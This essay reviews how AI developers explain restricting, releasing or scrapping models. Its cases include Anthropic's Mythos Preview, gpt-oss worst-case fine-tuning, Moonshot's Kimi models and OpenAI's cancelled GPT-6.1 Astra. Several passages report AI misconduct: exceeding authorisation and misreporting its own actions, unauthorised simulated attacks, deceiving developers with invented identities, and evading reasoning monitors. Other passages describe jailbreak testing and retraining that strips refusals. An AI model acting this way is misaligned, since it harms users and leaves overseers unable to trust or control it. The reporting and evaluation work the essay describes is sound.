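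It's unclear from the footnote which of these accounts is right, but on any of them the decision was discretionary. Daniels had hoped that published rationales would build up into a kind of case law. A rule such as "withhold any model that can do this" would have let outsiders check whether Anthropic treated its next model the same way, and Anthropic would have had to break that rule to reverse its decision.

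Critics also accused Anthropic of breaking a rule that did apply. Under the policy, the company must publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones. An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that this duty arose when partners first got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by the time Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April. The dispute is over whether giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it.

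### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's announcement described three examples, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

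For many flaws that nobody had yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the hash, but anyone who later sees the document can repeat the computation and confirm that it has not changed. This let Anthropic commit in April to claims that it would reveal once a fix was available. It partly solves the problem that the invented company Larkfield faced, where proof of the danger would have helped attackers. But outsiders cannot judge from a hash how serious a flaw is until the details come out, and even then they cannot tell from it how much of the work the model did.

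Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word for the danger because the company had demonstrated enough flaws in public, the largest technology and security firms were cooperating with it, and a false claim would soon have backfired. The firms' cooperation suggests that the model was useful to them, but it is weaker evidence that the model was too dangerous for everyone else. Google builds competing models, but it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were going to carry Mythos Preview on their cloud services, and the partners received free use of it.

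Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided better evidence. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites Mozilla's report that it used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Mozilla had to repair its own code, so it had little reason to count flaws that were not there. According to Anthropic, the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June.

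In a separate, partly redacted risk report, Anthropic also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. These admissions are some evidence of its honesty, though a sceptic could answer that a company selling powerful technology loses little by calling it alarming.

### The sceptics' case

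Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, objected that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate, meaning the share of reported flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. A count of "thousands" of flaws is hard to judge without that rate, because a tool that reports a thousand flaws is much less impressive if experts must throw out nine hundred. The omission mattered more in June, when Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck in security was now checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws that such models found.

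Khlaaf also described the announcement as strategic, meant to show that the company was "open for business", and pointed out that the restriction kept independent experts from evaluating Anthropic's claims. A developer will give fewer people access to a model it believes is more dangerous, so fewer people can check whether it is right.

The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that the model had faced an easier target than attackers do, because the testers had turned off "sandboxing", which confines a program so that a break-in cannot spread to the rest of the machine. He also wrote that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified set-up, and that Mythos was only incrementally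 better than its recent predecessors. Marcus felt that "we were played", though he accepted that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical defences.

If open-weight models can do the same work, Anthropic protected nobody by withholding Claude Mythos Preview. The security researcher Bruce Schneier said in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, that many smaller models were just as capable. But Marcus's qualification about simplified set-ups is important, because finding a flaw in a passage of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. To settle the question, someone would have to give both kinds of model the same unsearched software and count the real flaws each found.

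Newport made a similar argument in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, citing a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6, which Newport called solid incremental progress. But the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4 per cent to 16.9, and the older model had already done well enough to leave little room for a large jump. On a harder test, which required turning a Firefox crash into control of the machine, Anthropic reported full success in 72.4 per cent of attempts for Mythos Preview and 0.9 per cent for Opus 4.6. That is a very large improvement, although Marcus's point about sandboxing limits what laboratory tests show about attacks on a real user.

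Other critics focused more on how the alarm benefited Anthropic. Emily Bender, in remarks to the BBC that the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab reproduced, saw a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The announcement may also have helped Anthropic raise money, since a model too powerful to sell appeals to investors.

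A shortage of computing power might also help explain why access to Mythos Preview was narrow, but the security argument better explains who got it. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's next model of the same class cost less than half as much, and Anthropic still rationed it among subscribers because it was unsure of its capacity. If the price of Mythos Preview reflects what it cost to run, Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to everyone. But a company that was only short of computing power could have sold access to whoever would pay most, for any purpose. It didn't need to choose maintainers of critical software, restrict them to security work and let them start free of charge.

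### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model, which partly answered Khlaaf's complaint. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

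The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic had set for its partners. The model's performance was still improving near that limit, and the institute expected it to get further with more tokens.

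The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once inside, but that it was uncertain whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts.

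These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the model's abilities, but they are less useful for judging whether the improvement was a leap. Newport could cite the rise from 16 steps to 22 as evidence against a leap, and Anthropic could cite the first complete attack as evidence for one. The complete attack probably matters more for a release decision, because an intruder who gets halfway through a network may gain little, and many real organisations have weak defences.

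The institute's test left several objections unanswered. It did not measure false positives or compare the model with conventional security tools. The network simulation compared Mythos Preview only with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it did not address the claim that open-weight models could do much of the same work. The test also did not check Anthropic's central claim that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software, for which Mozilla's repairs are better evidence.

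### Fable 5 and the question of timing

On 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to its Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5 was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview and much better than Claude Opus 4.8, the best model then on general sale.

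Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The public was therefore supposed to get roughly the same cyber capabilities it already had.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a public version. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview itself to the public, however, and in April it had said it hoped to offer models of this class once it had better safeguards. The release was therefore consistent with its stated reason for waiting.

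Anthropic said that the safeguards were now strong enough. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic backed this with tests in which outside hackers, working for rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Other outside testers also failed to find one, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

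This explanation has to be reconciled with Anthropic's statement a week earlier. On 2 June, when it announced about 150 new Glasswing partners, Anthropic said that general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Anthropic is unlikely to have developed them in seven days. A launch with outside testing and a system card of over 300 pages takes longer than that to prepare, so the company was presumably almost ready to launch when it said it had not yet developed the safeguards.

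A charitable explanation is that Anthropic had only partly reached its goal in that week and decided to release the model anyway. In the same passage, it described the challenge as making safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to stop defenders. The safeguards it released were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic admitted that they caught harmless requests. It also admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model as soon as it could. That decision is reasonable, since blocked requests go to a weaker model and blocking them does little harm, but Anthropic did not tell readers on 2 June that it was considering such a compromise.

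Even so, stronger safeguards explain only why Anthropic thought it could release the model, not why it was in a hurry. Anthropic said it wanted to bring the model's benefits to as many people as possible, but it also stood to earn a lot of money. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Nolan noted that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Nothing public shows that the filing affected the date, and a company that had finished its safeguards would have wanted to release the model anyway. Outsiders could have told the two explanations apart more easily if Anthropic had said in April what score on what test would count as robust enough, because a threshold set in advance would have been hard to adjust to suit its commercial plans.

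### Was 63 days long enough?

Landolt and colleagues tried to calculate how long a head start defenders need. They treated a release as a three-player game. The developer moves first and chooses how many weeks only defenders will have the new model. A defender and an attacker then race to deal with the same flaws. Each attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on which model that player has.

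| Step | Chance of success per week with Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an attack that uses it | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a repair | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the repair | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Work out an attack from a published repair | 0.17 | 0.29 |

A step with a 0.31 chance of success each week takes 1/0.31, or a little over three weeks, on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks to find a flaw and write an attack (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to find the flaw, write and test a repair, and spend a week sending it out (1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1). If both have Mythos Preview, the attack is ready about three weeks before the repair. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly twelve weeks, so the repair comes first. Anthropic's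 argument is missing the premise that equal access favours the attacker because the defender has more to do.

Landolt and colleagues assumed that users then take nine weeks to install the repair, based on an industry average of 63 days to deal with a known flaw. Anthropic's two announcements were also nine weeks apart, but this is a coincidence.

The best head start in the model was 24 weeks when the two sides were racing over two flaws, which would have lasted from 7 April to late September. With one flaw, the median was 12 weeks, and most runs gave between 9 and 15. Anthropic's 63 days, or 9 weeks, is well short of the two-flaw figure and at the bottom of the one-flaw range.

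The comparison is less damaging to Anthropic than it looks, mainly because the game leaves out safeguards. It assumes attackers get the new model's full abilities on the day of public release. In June they instead got Fable 5, whose safeguards passed their cyber requests to Opus 4.8. The defenders' head start continued after the release, but only as long as the safeguards held. Many partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, so their head start was longer than 63 days.

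The length of the window also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues had no public figure for what a week's delay costs a developer, so they chose one, and a higher cost gives a shorter window. The chances in the table came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which played five security experts reading test results and the developers' own system cards, so the estimates rest partly on what Anthropic said about its model. The game models at most three flaws, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands and many teams worked on them at once. It also assumes that defenders can see how far attackers have got, that attackers care only about doing damage, and that no rival developer releases a similar model in the meantime, though Anthropic expected many rivals to have one within six to twelve months.

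Landolt and colleagues accept that they have identified a strategy but not a precise duration. Their finding about strategy is more robust. When they varied the estimates for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, giving defenders the model first was better than either releasing it publicly at once or withholding it from everyone in 95 per cent of runs. This supports the design of Glasswing, but it can't show whether Anthropic ended the wait too soon.

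### Power in few hands

Restricting a model concentrates its power among those who have access to it. From late February, Anthropic's staff could use a tool that found ways into every major operating system, and within weeks so could some of the richest companies in the world. Those companies could repair their products while smaller competitors waited. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a broader objection, that talk of danger helps to hold off regulators and gives large technology companies more control over AI's future.

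Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic could have used the flaws itself and had, unusually, turned down that power. General release would also have given the power to criminals, and the game above suggests that they would have gained more from it than defenders. Restricted access can also help people outside the programme, because when a partner repairs Linux or FFmpeg, every user can install the repair. Anthropic extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries in June, and in October to security professionals who apply and qualify, with three levels of access.

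These replies defend Anthropic's use of its power well, but they are less reassuring for an organisation that is slow to install patches. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and according to the table, an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 29 per cent chance each week of turning a patch into a working attack. A hospital with no access to the model and nobody to update its computers could therefore be in more danger for a time after a partner releases a patch for software the hospital uses.

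The replies also leave open who should have chosen the partners. Lazar's question about the authority to decide applies more clearly here than to most releases, because the choice affected the security of people who had no say in it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over such work. It also argued that the US and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI, which would give people elsewhere little reason to regard its choice of partners as neutral. A later US directive blocked foreign nationals from using Mythos. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, the directive shut out even the AI Security Institute of the UK, a US ally, though the institute's test had given outsiders some of their best evidence about the model.

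## How do developers explain releasing a model or scrapping one?

OpenAI had to explain why people should wait for GPT-2, and Anthropic had to do the same for Mythos Preview. More often, a developer wants to release a finished model and has to explain why that is safe enough. Developers mostly rely on five arguments.

| Argument | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wide benefit | Many people will gain from the model | Who gains, how much, and why narrower access would not serve them |
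| Outside scrutiny | More people will find and fix its flaws | Outsiders do examine it, and repairs reach those running copies |
| Competition | Holding back only gives the lead to someone else | A rival is about to release a comparable model on terms that are no safer |
| Little added risk | Attackers can already get something about as good | Comparison with what attackers can get, after they have altered the model |
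| Adequate safeguards | Protections will stop serious misuse | Outsiders attack the protections, and the developer sets the pass mark beforehand |

A developer that hosts its own model can justify releasing it by pointing to its safeguards, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards out, so the developer has to show that the model adds little risk even without safeguards.

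Competition explains why a company wants to release a model, but it is relevant to safety only if a rival's model would reach the same attackers anyway. Competitive reasons can also be hard to separate from ordinary business ones. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights, which would let other companies host the model for users Moonshot could not serve.

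Opponents of open weights have commercial interests too. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". In Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, in effect answered all such warnings by saying that the heads of US labs would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw a serious competitor. He may be right about their motives, but that doesn't show open weights are safe.

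### Meta's case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known case for open weights in an open letter in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that people could adapt an open model to their own needs without depending on a supplier, and that wide scrutiny would make open models safer than closed ones. He also said Meta could afford to give its models away because its business did not rely on selling access to them.

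A year later Zuckerberg published another letter, about AI that surpasses human ability and serves each person's own goals. This time he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta said afterwards that it would keep releasing leading open models, had never published everything it built, and expected to train both open and closed models.

The two letters are hard to reconcile. If scrutiny makes a model safer, the case for openness should get stronger as models get more dangerous. Zuckerberg could answer that some harms are too severe to risk while outsiders look for flaws. He had told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed qualitatively. But the 2025 letter mentioned new safety concerns without naming a test result or a specific danger, so readers could not tell whether Meta had learned something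 about its models or had changed its business plan.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the researchers had achieved something unexpected and needed more time. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reported that in July he postponed the model indefinitely for more safety tests. He pointed out that nobody can take weights back once they are released. Moonshot had released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight rival, the day before the second delay, so a skeptic could have attributed that delay to competition.

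OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and described its tests in unusual detail. Its researchers retrained the model as an attacker might and measured the result, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models had often reported how frequently the released version refused dangerous requests, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would retrain the model before using it.

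They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own best training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. First they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general ability. Next they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

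For biology, they trained the model to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols containing mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. One test covered the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Readers would have learned almost nothing from a refusal rate about what an attacker could get out of the model. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols.

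The hacking version trained on 264 exercises in breaking into systems but improved very little. Its gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and it failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would have trouble doing so on a live system without being noticed.

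OpenAI's safety framework sets a "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The case for releasing gpt-oss went roughly as follows:

1. A capable attacker could not get much more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI's own researchers did.
2. What they got was, on average, no more capable than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered as a service.
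3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High.
4. So gpt-oss would stay below High even in an attacker's hands.
5. Other open-weight models were already nearly as good at most of the biology tests, so gpt-oss would add little to what attackers had.

The first step is the most doubtful, because the test used the methods of 2025 and the weights will be available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some of the model's potential. They had little training data, gave the model only simple tools, and did not try to teach it the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. The second step held in their own tests, where the retrained model beat o3 on only one biology measure, by one point. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models did about equally well.

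The third step depends on OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and there was little room for error. In July the company had begun treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The fifth step is stronger than it looks because the researchers compared their retrained model with rivals' models that they had not retrained. They therefore probably understated what attackers could already do and overstated what gpt-oss would add. Even so, the retrained model scored only about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's tests than a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could browse the web.

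But the argument about added risk has the same weakness as OpenAI's last step with GPT-2 in 2019, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and wanted developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI did so here by using the High level as a ceiling.

The five steps still do not fully settle whether to release the model. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision, but that the final judgement also depended on threat models, safeguards and other factors. They did not say what result would have stopped the release, or weigh the benefits against the remaining risk. OpenAI did get outside comments on the work, including from SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

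Specialists cite the paper in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). These citations are evidence that researchers found the method useful, but not that they thought OpenAI was right to publish the weights.

### Removing a skill before release

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data. This seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way.

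Moonshot took a similar approach to hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice exercises but kept general coding. It announced the model in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which it did. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

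Moonshot also argued that open weights help defenders by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

That standard is easier to meet than the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss. The frontier includes closed models, so a model can be well behind it and still be much better than anything an attacker can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have been such a model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent on the same test. Even after Moonshot gave up 9.5 points, the model it published scored 48 points higher than the predecessor.

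The British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, in July. They concluded in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it was significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the latest leading models. But it beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and set a new high for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot therefore had a good argument that K3.1 Pro did not advance the frontier, but a poor one that it added little risk.

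The 81 per cent score is also for the model as Moonshot published it. A skilled attacker could put hacking material back in, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss, and the relevant score is the one the model would get after that. Removing the material has some value because it makes the attacker's work harder and more expensive, but the 9.5-point difference doesn't measure how much harder.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a launch post, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until the weights came out. After that, outsiders could test the published model but not the version that scored 90.5 per cent, so they had to take Moonshot's word for the size of the reduction. Moonshot may also have been thinking of the export controls that China had proposed the week before on AI tools for writing malware and finding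 software flaws.

### Releases without the documents

OpenAI and Moonshot both gave explanations that outsiders could challenge. During 2025, several developers released models before publishing their safety reports, or never published the reports at all. By May, such reports were often missing at launch and could take months to appear, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

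Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short report on it, called a model card, about three weeks later. Google said that the first version was experimental and that it would publish documents when the model became generally available. Critics replied that people were already using the model, and that the card, once published, included too little about tests for dangerous abilities. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking a safety reporting commitment it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and asked it to set firm deadlines for its reports. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments.

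In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that system cards were voluntary, so developers could decide whether and when to publish them. He also called them the industry's main tool for transparency about safety tests.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report, having already missed its own deadline for a safety document in May. Researchers at competing companies objected in public. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called the release irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested for dangerous abilities, which left the critics asking for the results. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release.

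Google and OpenAI both relied on a definition to argue that no document was due. Google said an experimental model had not really been released, and OpenAI said its model was not at the frontier. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's discussion of the risks of Mythos Preview was of the same kind. In each case the developer had promised a document and also decided when it was due. A rule requiring the document when anyone outside the company first uses the model would leave less to argue about.

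The criticism had some effect. Google and xAI published the missing cards, and in May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page with ongoing results on harmful content, false statements and attempts to get past its safeguards. But some gaps remained. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. Later laws made some of this reporting compulsory.

A system card can be published on time and still be unclear. OpenAI published one on 3 September 2026, the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the section on alignment, meaning how well the model does what people intend, six days after publishing the card. It added that seeing no failures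 in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere, an important qualification that the first customers did not have when making their decisions.

### The model that OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra mainly by its safeguards. Two days before the release, it had said the model was so capable that it needed extra layers of protection, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. It then gave users access in stages, starting with some cybersecurity customers. In its safety overview, OpenAI said the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for example in handling requests to help plan violence. Such a comparison shows that a model is safer than the last one, which may not be enough if the new model can also do more damage.

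On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within the scope of its task and the user's authorisation, or in how it reported its work to the user (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, 2026).

The model sometimes went ahead without asking, or used outside tools when that could be risky, and it did not always report its actions truthfully. An agent of this kind works alone on a person's files and accounts. If it exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, the owner may not find out in time to undo the damage.

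In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also explained why the problem was hard to fix. OpenAI wanted the model to keep going when a task became difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models, but a model that is less willing to give up is also more likely to go past a limit. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that OpenAI hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base while it investigated.

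OpenAI explained the risk clearly and named one of the alternatives it had in mind. But it gave no scores and did not define the standard, so outsiders could not tell how far short the model had fallen.

Most of the academics whom journalists consulted welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the model's rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of remarks for journalists, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since no one would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. In the same collection, Fazl Barez of Oxford was pleased that a company would stop a release over safety tests, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out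 how OpenAI had decided.

Other experts were less comfortable with what the decision revealed. Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called it a welcome sign but wanted government-approved regulators to verify safety, according to KBC, the Kenyan broadcaster. Gina Neff of Cambridge thought it showed how much more OpenAI had to do to make its products safe. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company but argues that no private company should make such decisions, because a rival with the same incentives might choose differently. This argument is close to Lazar's question about who has the authority to decide, which OpenAI could not have answered with more test results.

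Jackson also pointed to a problem with the model already on sale. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra available despite these faults, although it had stopped another model for doing worse than GPT-6 Astra on similar ones.

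### The successor and the missing bar

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* justified the release mostly by the model's usefulness and price. For example, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

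OpenAI was less flattering in the system card, where it wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz thought that similar scores meant the company was losing ground, because he expected tests to become more misleading over time. But he approved of how plainly OpenAI reported that the model had also become less resistant to tricks for getting past its safeguards.

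OpenAI scrapped one model partly because it reported its work poorly, then released another that, in one respect, reported its work worse than the model it replaced. The two decisions can be consistent. Failing to mention an obstacle may be less serious than giving a false account of what one did, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than GPT-6.1 at staying within its instructions. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its monitoring. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or a stated standard, outsiders could not tell whether the new model had met a standard that the scrapped one missed, or whether OpenAI had become more willing to accept the fault.

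### Is "fell short" easier to believe than "too powerful"?

Critics had accused OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in April 2026 of advertising their models by calling them dangerous. That charge was harder to make about GPT-6.1 Astra. Calling a model too powerful to release also praises it, but few customers want an assistant that ignores its instructions and misreports its work. Speaking publicly also had a downside for OpenAI, as users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about safety.

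Jackson still expected people to say that OpenAI was scrapping the model to excite investors, and answered them in advance. Reece (2026), in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, had a milder suspicion. The news appeared on the eve of OpenAI's conference for software developers and quoted a company official, and Reece presumed that OpenAI had arranged it so nobody would expect the new model there. That would explain the timing of the announcement without casting doubt on the reason for it.

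An admission of failure can also hide an ordinary product delay. A company whose model is late or disappointing might prefer to say that it missed an "extremely high bar" for safety, in Jain's phrase, because that sounds responsible. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they can't test a scrapped model. Mozilla could confirm that Mythos Preview found real flaws, but no partner had GPT-6.1 Astra.

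The wording may also have had little to do with the experts' warmer response. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government system, so the danger of agents exceeding their instructions was already proven. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. And because OpenAI didn't give the scrapped model to any outside customers, it didn't face the complaint made about Anthropic's partners, that a few rich companies had gained an advantage over everyone else.

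## Do explanations raise trust in controlled experiments?

Nobody can tell how much OpenAI's explanation for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra contributed to the experts' approval, because the experts may have been reacting to the decision itself or to recent events. Experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation by giving randomly assigned groups different accounts of the same company or decision and comparing their responses. Explaining usually helps in these experiments, but the benefit ranges from large to barely detectable, and a poor explanation can do more harm than giving none.

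### Grading imaginary AI companies

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade fictional AI companies. Five short statements described each company's explanations, benevolence, standards, training data and reliability. Each statement had three versions, which the researchers ranked from worst to best, making 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them. The first 13 were practice, although participants didn't know this, and the main analysis used the remaining 27 from each person, or 16,200 grades.

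Because the statements varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a company's grade.

| Statement | Worst version | Points added by the middle version | Points added by the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of its technology | None | 0.87 (selective) | 1.82 (full) |
| Benevolence | Does not envision benefits for society, ignores feedback | 0.69 (envisions benefits, ignores feedback) | 1.52 (envisions benefits, uses feedback) |
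| Standards | Its own | 0.47 (national) | 0.62 (international) |
| Training data | A little public data | 0.43 (a lot of public data) | 0.02 (a little data of its own design) |
| Reliability | Copes with standard environments | 0.12 (and certain complex ones) | 0.14 (and a variety of complex ones) |

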